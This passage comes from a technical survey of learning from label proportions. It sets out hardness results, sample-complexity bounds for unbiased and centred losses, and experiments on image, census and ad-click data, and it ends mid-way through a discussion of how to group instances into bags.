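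| Bags | A fast algorithm satisfies at least | Satisfying more than this is NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Size at most 2 | 2/5 | 4/9 |
| Size at most 3 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Size at most $k$, for $k \ge 4$ | no constant share known | $1/k$ |

The guarantee drops sharply at size three because a proportion no longer determines the sign of each product. In a mixed bag of three, some pair lies on opposite sides of the boundary, but the proportion does not identify which pair. For larger bags, Saket gives an algorithm only for a weaker goal, which counts a mixed bag as satisfied if the classifier gives its instances at least two different labels. The algorithm satisfies a share of the bags of order $1/k$.

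The limit of $1/k$ comes from bags that Saket builds to encode an NP-hard problem. Unless a linear classifier corresponds to a good solution to that problem, it does essentially no better than labelling each instance positive at random with some fixed probability $a$. Random labels satisfy a bag of $k$ instances with $j$ positives with probability $\binom{k}{j}a^j(1-a)^{k-j}$. If equal shares of the bags have $1, 2, \dots, k$ positives, the average of these probabilities is at most $1/k$, because the probabilities of all possible counts add up to 1. For pairs, a collection with two thirds mixed pairs and one third all-positive pairs is harder still, because random labels satisfy a share $\tfrac23 \cdot 2a(1-a) + \tfrac13 a^2$ of it, which is never more than $4/9$.

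### ORs, parities and boosting

An OR is a special case of a linear classifier: add up the chosen features and check whether the total exceeds one half. One might hope that looking only for ORs would simplify the search, but it does the opposite. Guruswami and Saket (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions*, proved the following for bags of at most two instances that some OR satisfies completely, and for any constants $\delta > 0$ and $\ell$:

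- It is NP-hard to find a formula of $\ell$ clauses joined by "and", where each clause is an OR, that satisfies even a share $\delta$ of the bags. With $\ell = 1$ this covers ORs themselves.
- It is NP-hard to find a formula of any number of terms joined by "or", where each term is an AND of at most $\ell$ variables or their negations, that satisfies a share $1/2 + \delta$ of the bags.

An algorithm that may return any linear classifier can satisfy 2/5 of the same bags, but one that must return an OR cannot guarantee satisfying even 1% of them. The hardness therefore depends on both the data and which classifiers the algorithm may return.

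For bags of at most $k$ instances that some parity satisfies, Guruswami and Saket proved that it is NP-hard to find a parity satisfying a share $k/2^{k-1} + \delta$ of the bags, for any constant $\delta > 0$. They also gave a fast randomised algorithm that satisfies a share $1/2^{k-2}$ on average. With pairs, the hardness bound rules nothing out and the algorithm satisfies every bag, because a mixed pair gives the equation $h(x_1) + h(x_2) = 1$, which Gaussian elimination can use. With three instances and one positive, the corresponding equation also allows three positives. Three of the four labellings that fit it (1,0,0; 0,1,0; and 0,0,1) have the right count, but 1,1,1 does not, hence the hardness bound of 3/4. The algorithm guarantees 1/2 for bags of three. For bags of 10, the bound is 2.0% and the guarantee is 0.4%.

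Sabato and Tishby used boosting for classifiers of whole bags, but *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels* (Makhija and Saket, 2024) proved that boosting fails for instance classifiers trained on proportions, even when every bag is a pair. For example, suppose three instances form three pairs, and each pair is said to contain exactly one positive. No labelling satisfies all three pairs, but however the pairs are weighted, some labelling satisfies at least two thirds of the weight. Makhija and Saket use points on a high-dimensional sphere to get the same effect at any accuracy from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. For every weighting of the bags, some linear classifier reaches that accuracy, but no classifier of any kind does noticeably better on the unweighted bags. Unlike the obstacle in the NP-hardness results, this one would remain even with unlimited computing time, because the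 better classifier does not exist.

Makhija and Saket did find another way to use a weak learner. They merge many small bags into large ones and add up the labels. If a classifier gets many small bags wrong, its errors rarely cancel exactly in a large union, so a classifier that is exactly right on even a modest share of the unions must be right on nearly all the small bags. This helps anyone with a learner for large bags, but it also means that exact matching on large bags is at least as hard as nearly perfect matching on small ones.

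### Gaussian features

All these hardness proofs rely on someone choosing which instances share a bag. In *PAC Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions*, Brahmbhatt, Saket and Raghuveer (2023) instead studied features that follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in several dimensions, with labels determined by a linear classifier without noise. Each bag has $k$ instances and a fixed proportion $\alpha$ of positives, and the positives and negatives are drawn independently from their respective sides of the classifier's boundary. Their algorithms find a classifier with low instance risk in polynomial time.

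The simplest case has uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, and a plane through the origin. Measured perpendicular to the plane, positives average $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and negatives $-0.80$. In every direction parallel to the plane, both average zero. If $w^*$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the plane, the mean of the instances in the bags is

$$(2\alpha - 1)\sqrt{2/\pi}\; w^*.$$

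With 70% positives, the average instance in a bag is expected to be a vector of length 0.32 that points straight toward the positive side. The learner only has to average enough instances to find its direction. The mean map would fail here because all the bags have the same proportion, but the Gaussian assumption supplies the missing equation by setting the mean of the whole population to zero.

The mean vanishes at $\alpha = 1/2$ and can point in the wrong direction when features are correlated. In these cases, Brahmbhatt and colleagues use covariances. In a bag of four with two positives, each instance has the opposite label from two of the other three, so two different instances from the bag have opposite labels with probability 2/3. For instances from two different bags, the probability is only 1/2. Instances from the same bag are therefore a little further apart on average, but only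 in the direction that determines the labels.

To find that direction, the algorithm estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma_B$ of single instances taken from different bags, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_D$ of the difference between two instances from the same bag. It then looks for the direction $w$ with the largest ratio of variances. If the plane passes through the centre of the distribution,

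$$\frac{w^\top \Sigma_D\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_B\, w} = 2 + \frac{\gamma^2 \kappa_2}{1 - \gamma^2 \kappa_1}, \qquad \kappa_1 = \frac{2}{\pi}(2\alpha-1)^2, \qquad \kappa_2 = \frac{16}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{k-1},$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation between $w \cdot x$ and $w^* \cdot x$ in the population. The ratio would be 2 in every direction if the instances in a bag were independent. Here it rises with $\gamma^2$ and peaks at $w = \pm w^*$, and standard linear algebra finds the peak without a search.

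In bags of 4 with half the items positive, the ratio peaks at 2.42, compared with 2 in uncorrelated directions. With bags of 50 it peaks at only 2.03, so the signal weakens as bags grow. The bound on the number of bags rises with the eighth power of $k$, although Brahmbhatt and colleagues attribute the high power to their analysis.

The ratio is the same for $w^*$ and $-w^*$. If $\alpha \neq 1/2$, the algorithm tries both on a fresh sample of bags and keeps the one that satisfies more. Brahmbhatt and colleagues justify this choice by proving that, given enough bags, a linear classifier that fails to satisfy a share $\varepsilon < 1/(4k)$ of them mislabels at most a share $4\varepsilon$ of the instances. If $\alpha = 1/2$, the usual ambiguity of half-positive bags remains. When the plane does not pass through the centre, the algorithm also has to find its position. It sorts each bag along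 the estimated direction and records the value of the lowest instance that would count as positive. It then sets the threshold to whichever of these values satisfies the most bags.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

Saket's theorems apply to some neural networks, because a network with 100 hidden units that each output 0 or 1 is a function of 100 linear classifiers, whatever its later layers compute. Unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, no fast training method, including gradient descent, can guarantee that such a network will exceed the limits in the table on every collection of bags.

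The theorems do not cover most modern networks, which have units with graded outputs and which engineers make larger when there are more data. If the bags do not overlap, a large enough network can fit them all by memorisation, but nothing guarantees that its labels are right. Saket notes that deep-learning methods for proportions are practical but have no non-trivial worst-case guarantee, even on data that a linear classifier fits perfectly.

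Worst-case hardness also does not mean that learning will fail on ordinary data. Ma and colleagues' networks labelled most test images correctly after training on random bags of 128. Matching each bag's label counts exactly is a strict standard for bags of that size. A classifier that mislabels 1% of instances at random would match the exact count in only about 40% of half-positive bags of 128, though most users would accept its accuracy. Saket also recommends the standard only for small bags.

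When the bags are random, as in the 2025 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, nobody can choose the grouping to encode a computationally hard problem. They give guarantees for this setting and variants of stochastic gradient descent that reduce the noise in the training signal.

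## How much data larger bags cost (2023 to 2026)

Random grouping prevents the worst cases in the hardness proofs, but it still discards information. Suppose someone has a million labelled instances, puts them into random bags of 100 and keeps only the proportion of positives in each bag. All the features remain, but 10,000 proportions replace the million labels. Several papers, all with authors at Google Research, quantify the resulting loss of accuracy.

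They share one setting, in which every instance and its hidden label are drawn independently from one distribution and instances are grouped into bags at random. A fraction $p$ of the population is positive, and $\alpha$ is the observed proportion of positives in a bag of size $k$. The learner's *excess error* is its instance risk minus that of the best classifier in the class it searches. The question is how much data the learner needs to get its excess error below a target $\beta$.

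### An unbiased estimate of the instance loss

For a given instance, let $\ell_1$ be the loss that a classifier's prediction incurs if the label is 1, and $\ell_0$ the loss if the label is 0. In 2023, Busa-Fekete and colleagues started from a crude substitute for the missing label, which treats every instance in a bag as positive with probability $\alpha$. This amounts to picking one of the bag's $k$ hidden labels at random. With probability $1/k$, the pick is the instance's own label. Otherwise it is the label of some other instance, which is positive with probability $p$ and has nothing to do with this one. On average, therefore,

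$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \ell_1 + (1-\alpha)\ell_0\big] = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true loss}] + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_0\big].$$

The last term requires no individual labels, since the average of all the bag proportions is a good estimate of $p$. Subtracting that term and multiplying by $k$ gives the EasyLLP loss:

$$\big[k(\alpha-p)+p\big]\,\ell_1 + \big[k(p-\alpha)+(1-p)\big]\,\ell_0.$$

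The two weights add up to 1. To see why the loss is unbiased, write the first weight for instance $j$ in terms of the hidden labels:

$$k(\alpha-p)+p = y_j + \sum_{i\ne j}(y_i - p).$$

This is the correct weight, $y_j$, plus noise from the other $k-1$ labels. The noise averages zero whatever the features of instance $j$ are.

Take a bag of 4 with two positives from a population that is 25% positive, so $k=4$, $p=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The weights are $4 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25$ for label 1 and $-0.25$ for label 0. The bag has one more positive than expected, and the formula adds this whole surplus to each instance's weight for label 1 because the bag's proportion doesn't show which instance is responsible. All four instances therefore get a weight of 1.25 for label 1, when the correct weight is 1 for the two positives and 0 for the two negatives. With squared loss, a prediction of 0.9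 then has an estimated loss of $1.25 \times 0.01 - 0.25 \times 0.81 = -0.19$, although the true loss is never negative. Other bags correct the error. A bag without positives, for example, gives its instances weights of $-0.75$ for label 1 and $1.75$ for label 0. Over many bags, the weight for label 1 averages 1 for positives and 0 for negatives.

The noise has variance $(k-1)p(1-p)$. With 25% positives, its standard deviation is 0.75 in bags of 4, 4.3 in bags of 100 and 13.7 in bags of 1,000, while the label it obscures is still 0 or 1. Averaging over the instances in a bag doesn't solve the problem, because they all share the same $\alpha$. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that the variance of a bag's average grows at most linearly with $k$, and more slowly if $p$ is close to 0 or 1. (Tossing a coin for each instance's label, instead of using $\alpha$ directly, would make the variance of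 a single instance's estimate grow as $k^2$.)

For $m$ bags, the resulting bound on the excess error is of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. Reaching an excess error of $\beta$ therefore takes about $k/\beta^2$ bags, or $k^2/\beta^2$ instances. With individual labels, $1/\beta^2$ instances would be enough. The strength of EasyLLP is that its bound holds for any bounded loss and a very wide range of classifiers.

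### Removing the bias of proportion matching

In *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, Li, Chen and colleagues started instead from proportion matching. Let $\hat\alpha$ be a classifier's average prediction in a bag and $\bar h$ its average prediction over the whole population. For random bags and squared loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[k(\hat\alpha-\alpha)^2\big] = L(h) + (k-1)(\bar h - p)^2,$$

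where $L(h)$ is the instance risk. Proportion matching minimises the sum of the two terms, and in large bags the second can outweigh the first. Suppose that a third of the population consists of positives of type A, a third of negatives of type A, and a third of positives of type B. A classifier that calls only type B positive is wrong about a third of the instances. One that calls only type A positive is wrong about two thirds, but it gets the overall share of positives right. Li and colleagues prove that, with bags of 7 or more and enough of them, proportion matching chooses the worse classifier.

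They fix this by subtracting the second term, which the learner can estimate from unlabelled instances and the bag proportions. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, this debiased loss needs about $k^2/\beta$ bags, or $k^3/\beta$ instances. They prove the same bound for EasyLLP, which is surprising because EasyLLP's estimate is noisy even for a perfect classifier. With bags of 2 and $p = 1/2$, a perfect classifier's estimated error is $-1/2$ on every bag with two equal labels and $+1/2$ on every mixed bag. But learning depends only on the difference between two classifiers' estimated errors, and much of the noise cancels from that difference when both are evaluated on the same bags.

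The rate $1/\beta$ is much better than $1/\beta^2$ for small targets, but the factor $k^3$ is worse than EasyLLP's $k^2$, and Li and colleagues expected that a better analysis could reduce it. In 2025, Busa-Fekete and colleagues reduced it to $k$ with a different loss. They subtract the averages before squaring:

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[(y_i - p) - (h(x_i) - \bar h)\big]\right)^2 + (\bar h - p)^2.$$

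The learner can compute this because it depends on the labels only through their sum, $k\alpha$. The terms in square brackets are independent and have mean zero, so the expected square of their sum is $k$ times the variance of $y - h(x)$. Dividing by $k$ and adding the squared mean, $(\bar h-p)^2$, gives exactly the expected squared loss on a single instance.

The centred loss has the same average as the loss of Li and colleagues but much less variance. A sum of $k$ independent terms with mean zero is typically of size $\sqrt{k}$, so its square divided by $k$ stays about the same as bags grow. Without centring, the sum also contains the systematic part $k(\bar h - p)$. Squaring the sum then produces a cross term between the systematic and random parts, which makes the variance grow in proportion to $k$.

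Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the true probability of a positive is $x^2$, and the model predicts $x$. The variance of the centred estimate was about 0.034 for most bag sizes, but 0.055 for bags of 256. The variance of both earlier estimates grew linearly with bag size.

Their theorem also needs protection from rare bags, whose loss can be as large as $4k$. It uses a *clipped* loss, which drops the squared term for any bag whose centred sum exceeds

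$$\sqrt{8k\ln(2/\theta)}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\beta}{16k^2}.$$

With bags of 100 and a target of 0.01, the cut-off is about 118 and the sum is typically 10 or less, so clipping almost never takes effect. It shifts the comparison between two classifiers by at most $\beta/(2k)$. But it limits how much any one bag can contribute, which the proof requires. Busa-Fekete and colleagues left clipping out of their experiments, and the loss still worked well.

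The number of bags that suffices is, apart from logarithms and the size of the class,

$$m \approx \frac{\gamma + \beta}{\beta^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the mean squared difference between the best predictor in the class and the true probabilities. The problem is *realizable* if the class contains the true probabilities, which makes $\gamma$ zero. About $1/\beta$ bags, or $k/\beta$ instances, are then enough. In general the bound is $1/\beta^2$ bags, or $k/\beta^2$ instances.

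Li and colleagues use "realizable" more strictly, for problems in which some classifier makes no errors. The 2025 definition allows random labels, as long as the class contains a predictor that gives the right probability for every instance. This assumption is more natural for advertising, where two people with identical features may well make different choices.

A second theorem in the 2025 paper gives the same rates for linear predictors trained by stochastic gradient descent, one bag at a time. The algorithm skips any bag whose average features are unusually far from the population average. Here the labels can be any bounded real numbers, so the result covers averages of numerical scores as well as proportions of positives.

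### From squared loss to other losses

Squared loss is a serious restriction, because most classifiers train on log loss, which penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, removed the restriction with an observation about binary labels. Any loss can take the form $f_1 + y f_2$, where $f_1 = \ell_0$ and $f_2 = \ell_1 - \ell_0$. In this notation, the average EasyLLP loss of a bag is

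$$\frac1k\sum_i f_1(x_i) + \frac{p}{k}\sum_i f_2(x_i) + (\alpha-p)\sum_i f_2(x_i).$$

The last term causes the trouble. It contains $k(\alpha - p)\bar f_2$, where $\bar f_2$ is the population average of $f_2$. This quantity averages zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate except a variance proportional to $k$. Applebaum and colleagues subtract it and replace the first two terms by their population averages:

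$$\bar f_1 + p\bar f_2 + (\alpha - p)\sum_i \big(f_2(x_i) - \bar f_2\big).$$

Now $\alpha - p$ is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the centred sum is of order $\sqrt{k}$, so their product does not grow with the bag size. The variance is at most 5/2 times the mean of $f_2^2$ for every bag size.

Log loss can be arbitrarily large, so one very large value can distort an average. Applebaum and colleagues therefore use a *median of means*, which splits the values into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Their algorithm compares the candidate classifiers in pairs, eliminates any that is clearly worse, and returns one of those that remain. It needs about $k/\beta^2$ instances if the losses have finite second moments. In realizable problems it needs about $k/\beta$ if the loss curves enough around its minimum. Log loss meets this condition if the predicted probabilities stay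 away from 0 and 1.

The result also covers bags of unequal sizes, with the average size in place of $k$, and problems with $c$ classes. If the number of instances of each class in a bag is given, the number of classes need not affect the bound for bounded losses. If the labels are numbers, such as purchases per customer from 0 to $c-1$, and only their total is given, the bound grows by a factor of $c^2$. In that case the method works for squared loss and a few others, but not for the usual multi-class log loss. An episode's return is also such a total, but the theorem assumes independent instances.

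### What one bag label is worth

The table collects the bounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class:

| Method | Conditions | Instances | Labels observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual labels | general | $1/\beta^2$ | $1/\beta^2$ |
| Individual labels | realizable | $1/\beta$ | $1/\beta$ |
| EasyLLP | general, bounded loss | $k^2/\beta^2$ | $k/\beta^2$ |
| Debiased squared difference (Li and colleagues) | a classifier without errors exists | $k^3/\beta$ | $k^2/\beta$ |
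| Centred losses (Busa-Fekete and colleagues 2025, Applebaum and colleagues) | general | $k/\beta^2$ | $1/\beta^2$ |
| Centred losses | realizable | $k/\beta$ | $1/\beta$ |

Since each bag has one label, the last column also counts bags. Its entries for the centred losses don't contain $k$ and match those for individual labels. The label of a random bag is therefore about as useful as one instance label, whether the bag holds 10 instances or 1,000. The million instances in bags of 100 are about as useful as 10,000 labelled instances.

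Busa-Fekete and colleagues showed in 2025 that no method can do better in general. They used a problem with only two candidate predictors, $h_1$ and $h_2$, one of which gives the true probabilities. The mean squared difference between the predictors is $\beta$, which is also the excess error of choosing the wrong one under squared loss. The difference between their average predictions is $\Delta$.

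If $|\Delta|$ is at least $\sqrt{\beta/(2k)}$, the learner can ignore the individual bags. It counts all the positives in the data and picks the candidate whose predicted total is closer to that count. This takes about $1/\Delta^2$ instances, whatever the bag size. For example, distinguishing candidates that predict 30% and 35% positives overall takes on the order of 400 instances.

If the candidates predict nearly the same total, the learner has to compare them bag by bag. For each bag, it measures how far the observed count is from the midpoint of the two predictions. A count above the midpoint favors the candidate with the higher prediction, and a count below it favors the other. The learner adds up these distances, signed by which candidate they favor, and chooses the candidate favored by the sum.

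The hardest case has two equally common types of instance. Suppose that, under $h_1$, type A is positive 60% of the time and type B 40%, while $h_2$ has the two figures the other way round. Then $\beta = 0.04$ and $\Delta = 0$. A bag tells the candidates apart only if it contains unequal numbers of the two types, as random bags usually do. The table shows bags with a typical surplus of type A, one standard deviation above half:

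| Bag size | Type A instances | Positives expected under $h_1$ | Under $h_2$ | Gap | Standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 55 | 51 | 49 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 5,010 | 4,990 | 20 | 49 |

The noise in the count and the gap between the predictions both grow as $\sqrt{k}$, so the gap is 0.41 times the noise in every row. A bag of 10,000 is therefore no better as evidence than a single labelled instance.

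Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that about $k/\beta$ instances are enough when $\Delta$ is close to zero, and that some problems with $\Delta = 0$ require that many. The lower bound holds because a bag's label carries information of order $\beta$ about which candidate is right, so any method needs on the order of $1/\beta$ bags.

The theorem about the algorithm assumes that $k$ is at least a constant divided by $\beta$. The constant in the proof is about 80, so the example would need bags of at least about 2,000. The lower bound also assumes large bags. The condition on the algorithm seems to be a limitation of the proof, which approximates sums over a bag by a normal distribution. The theorem for the centred loss has no such condition and loses only logarithmic factors.

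The bag-by-bag test extends to more than two candidates through pairwise comparisons, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues do not know how to make it work in non-realizable problems. The relationship between bag size and the amount of data needed holds only for random bags, so bags of similar instances and the dependent steps of an episode need separate error bounds.

### Labels without noise

The labels in the hardest case are close to coin tosses. When the features determine the labels exactly, a bag label can be worth much more than one instance label. Li and colleagues studied the rule that picks the classifier with exactly the right count in as many bags as possible. Each mislabelled instance moves the predicted count up or down by one, so an odd number of mistakes in a bag can never cancel. If a classifier mislabels a share $L$ of the instances, the share of bags with an odd number of mistakes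 is

$$\frac12 - \frac12(1-2L)^k.$$

If a classifier is wrong about one instance in 1,000, the label of a bag of 100 instances has a 9.1% chance of revealing an error. This is about 90 times the chance for a single instance label.

Li and colleagues use this argument to prove that about $v\log k/\beta$ bags are enough when $\beta$ is below $1/(4k)$. Here $v$ is the VC dimension, and the estimate again leaves out a logarithm of $\beta$. The theorem requires bags of at least 11 items and a class that contains the reverse of each of its classifiers. Even this bound seems pessimistic for very small errors, where the formula gives nearly $k$ chances per bag to catch a mistake.

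Exact counting works poorly when the labels are noisy. If all instances look alike and slightly more than half are positive, the only sensible classifiers are "always positive" and "always negative". Each gets the exact count right only in bags where every label matches its prediction, and only about two in a million bags of 20 have labels that are all equal. The rule therefore needs a number of bags exponential in the bag size $k$ to choose between the two classifiers, while comparing them on the total count across all bags would take far fewer.

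### Accurate proportions and accurate labels

Needing a number of instances that grows linearly with bag size $k$ seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' bound for predicting proportions, which grows only logarithmically, but this is partly because their bound counts bags. The number of bags needed for the centred losses hardly grows with $k$.

The other part is that Yu and colleagues set their target for the error in the proportions, which understates the instance error more as bags grow. If a classifier predicts the right overall share of positives, an instance error of 1% means a typical proportion error of 0.03 in bags of 10 and 0.003 in bags of 1,000. Guaranteeing the same instance accuracy through the bound for proportions therefore requires a proportion error ten times smaller in the larger bags. The number of bags in that bound grows with the inverse square of the error, so it rises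 by a factor of 100. The centred losses avoid this increase by estimating the instance loss directly.

### Results on real data

Li and colleagues trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits (MNIST) and animals from machines in small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives the percentage of single test images that their largest network got wrong. EasyLLP and proportion matching used log loss:

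| Data | Bag size | Bags | EasyLLP | Proportion matching | Debiased squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 6,000 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | 100 | 600 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | 1,000 | 60 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| | 100 | 500 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| | 1,000 | 50 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

With bags of 1,000, the networks barely beat always answering "animal", which is wrong on 40% of the photographs. But on digits, a network trained on 600 bags had an error of 0.8%, which is probably far better than the same network would manage with 600 labelled digits. It is almost always clear whether a digit is even, so this task is close to the case without noise, where bags are more useful.

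EasyLLP did well early in training and then overfitted, which is consistent with its high variance. Proportion matching did as well as the debiased loss despite its possible bias. Li and colleagues explain that a flexible network can label instances well while also matching the overall share of positives, so the bias term shrinks to almost zero. Debiasing still made training faster. On CIFAR-10, when every update used the full data set, proportion matching stalled for about 25 passes through the data before improving.

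Busa-Fekete and colleagues' 2025 experiments used the same two tasks, as well as the census data on income and simulated particle collisions, some of which produce a Higgs boson. They compared their centred loss with EasyLLP, Li and colleagues' debiased loss, and two versions of proportion matching, in bags of 1 to 512. The centred loss had the highest accuracy at every bag size and length of training. Its lead was largest with big bags and after a few passes through the data, so part of its advantage is that it learns faster.

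Applebaum and colleagues got more mixed results. They measured log loss on single test instances and combined their estimator with ordinary gradient training instead of the pairwise tournament from their theorem. On the image, census and particle data, proportion matching was best with small bags. Their own method was better with large bags, except when classifying digits as even or odd. With bags of 2,048, no method did better than a trivial predictor.

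They also ran a test closer to the advertising problem that motivates this work, using a public data set of ad views from the company Criteo. The model had to predict clicks in each new chunk of 65,536 views before it received the chunk's bag labels. Proportion matching again did well with small bags, but the new loss did better throughout the stream with bags of 2,048.

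## What to fit to an aggregate label and how to form bags (2023 to 2024)

When labels are noisy, the label of a random bag is about as useful as one instance label, however large the bag. But bags don't have to be random, since an advertising platform decides which users to count together and a laboratory decides which samples to pool. The best grouping depends on the training loss.

The *bag-level loss* compares the bag's mean label with the average prediction for the bag, as proportion matching does. The *instance-level loss* compares the mean label with each instance's prediction, so one can simply copy the mean label onto every instance and train as usual. *PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) adds that this loss suits training on a stream of data, because the instances of a bag don't have to arrive in the same batch.

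### How the two losses differ

For squared error, the difference between the losses has a simple form. Let $\bar y$ be the bag's mean label, $f_i$ the prediction for instance $i$, and $\bar f$ the average prediction. Then

$$\bar y - f_i = (\bar y - \bar f) + (\bar f - f_i).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the bag gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is $2(\bar y - \bar f)$ times the average of $\bar f - f_i$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Therefore

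$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(\bar y - f_i)^2 = (\bar y-\bar f)^2 + \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The left side is the instance-level loss, and the right side is the bag-level loss plus the variance of the predictions within the bag. With predictions of 0.2 and 0.6 and a mean label of 0.5, the instance-level loss is $(0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05$. The average prediction is 0.4, so the bag-level loss is 0.01, and the variance is the remaining 0.04.

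Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, conclude that the instance-level loss is the bag-level loss plus a regulariser, a penalty meant to keep the model from fitting noise. The penalty doesn't depend on the labels, so it discourages all differences between predictions within a bag, including correct ones. If the hidden labels are 0 and 1, predicting 0 and 1 gives a bag-level loss of 0 but an instance-level loss of 0.25. Predicting 0.5 for both instances makes both losses 0, so the bag-level loss is the same for the right and wrong predictions, while the instance-level loss is lower for the wrong ones.

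In random bags, only $1/k$ of a bag's mean label comes from the instance itself. If a share $p$ of the population is positive and the instance is positive with probability $q$, its bag's mean label is on average

$$p + \frac{q-p}{k}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and bags of 10, instances with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have average bag labels of 0.54 and 0.46. A model that fits these labels well ranks the instances correctly, but the differences it predicts between them are ten times too small. The EasyLLP loss corrects this shrinkage but is much noisier.

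### When each loss wins

Javanmard, Chen and colleagues calculated the exact prediction error of both losses for linear regression with many features. They assume that the features are uncorrelated Gaussians with variance 1 and that the bags do not depend on the data. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, where the sum has variance 1 and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The numbers of instances and features grow together at a fixed ratio of $\psi$ instances per feature. The error is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the weighted sum, so it excludes the noise in new labels.

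For the bag-level loss, the error approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\psi/k - 1}.$$

There is no bias, and the variance is the same as in ordinary regression with one labelled instance per bag. The formula requires more than $k$ instances per feature. For the instance-level loss, the error approaches

$$\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\Big(1+\frac{2-\psi}{k(\psi-1)}\Big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{k(\psi-1)}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the shrinking of differences, and the second is the variance, which is much smaller than that of the bag-level loss. The table applies both formulas to bags of 5. Its last column gives the largest share of the labels' variance that the features can explain before the bag-level loss becomes the better choice:

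| Instances per feature | Error with the bag-level loss | Error with the instance-level loss | Instance-level loss wins up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $5\sigma^2$ | $0.67 + 0.04\sigma^2$ | 88% |
| 10 | $\sigma^2$ | $0.66 + 0.02\sigma^2$ | 60% |
| 100 | $0.05\sigma^2$ | $0.64 + 0.002\sigma^2$ | 7% |

The instance-level loss thus does better when data are scarce or labels are noisy, but its predictions are still not very accurate. Predicting the population mean for every instance gives an error of 1, so an error of about 0.65 is only about a third lower than that baseline.

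A compromise between the bag-level and instance-level losses often does better than either. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues multiply the variance penalty by a number $\rho$ between 0, which gives the bag-level loss, and 1, which gives the instance-level loss. Raising $\rho$ increases the bias and reduces the variance. Larger bags increase the bias whenever $\rho$ is positive. They also increase the variance when $\rho$ is small, because there are fewer labels, but reduce it when $\rho$ is close to 1, because each label averages out more noise.

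They also trained a small neural network to predict Boston house prices from bags of 80 to 240 homes. The best $\rho$ was 0 for bags of 80, 1 for bags of 240, and in between for intermediate sizes. This trend agrees with the theory, but the data set has only 506 homes, enough for just two non-overlapping bags of 240. With so few labels, it is not surprising that the strongest penalty worked best.

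Choosing $\rho$ without instance labels is difficult. The usual method is to compare settings on held-out data, but with held-out bags one can measure only the bag-level error, which understates the instance error more as bags grow. In an example from *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (2024), a model that always makes the same prediction has a squared error $k$ times smaller on random bags of size $k$ than on instances.

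### Bag size under differential privacy

Larger bags can help when the labels need formal privacy protection. A procedure has *label differential privacy* with privacy budget $\varepsilon$ if changing one person's label changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues cap extreme labels, average the labels in each bag, and add random noise from a Laplace distribution. Each label has $1/k$ of the weight in the mean of a bag of $k$ labels, so the noise can be $k$ times smaller than for a single label.

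Whether the smaller noise makes up for having fewer labels depends on the loss. Leaving out factors that don't depend on bag size, their formula for the error reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\psi-k} \quad\text{for the bag-level loss and}\quad \frac{1}{k^2(\psi-1)} \quad\text{for the instance-level loss.}$$

The error grows with $k$ under the bag-level loss, so single instances are best, and falls with $k$ under the instance-level loss, so the largest bags are best. With 10 instances per feature, going from single instances to bags of 5 multiplies the error by 1.8 under the bag-level loss and divides it by 25 under the instance-level loss. When Javanmard, Chen and colleagues varied $\rho$ and let $k$ range from 1 to 5, the best bag size jumped from 1 to 5 as $\rho$ passed a threshold. The best combination overall was $\rho = 1$ with bags of 5.

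This result depends on the privacy noise being very large. The cap on labels rises slowly with the size of the data set, and the noise rises with it. In the limit, the noise is so much larger than the bias of the instance-level loss that the formula omits the bias. In practice the bias can matter more. In simulations with logistic regression, random bags and the instance-level loss, Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni found that larger bags gave worse predictions at every privacy budget they tried.

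### Grouping instances with similar labels

Copying a bag's mean label onto its instances does little harm if they all have nearly the same expected label. Take four instances with expected labels 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and put them into two bags of two:

| Bags | Mean labels | Squared distances from the bag means, summed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2; 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.15 and 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.8; 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.49 |
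| 0.1 and 0.9; 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |

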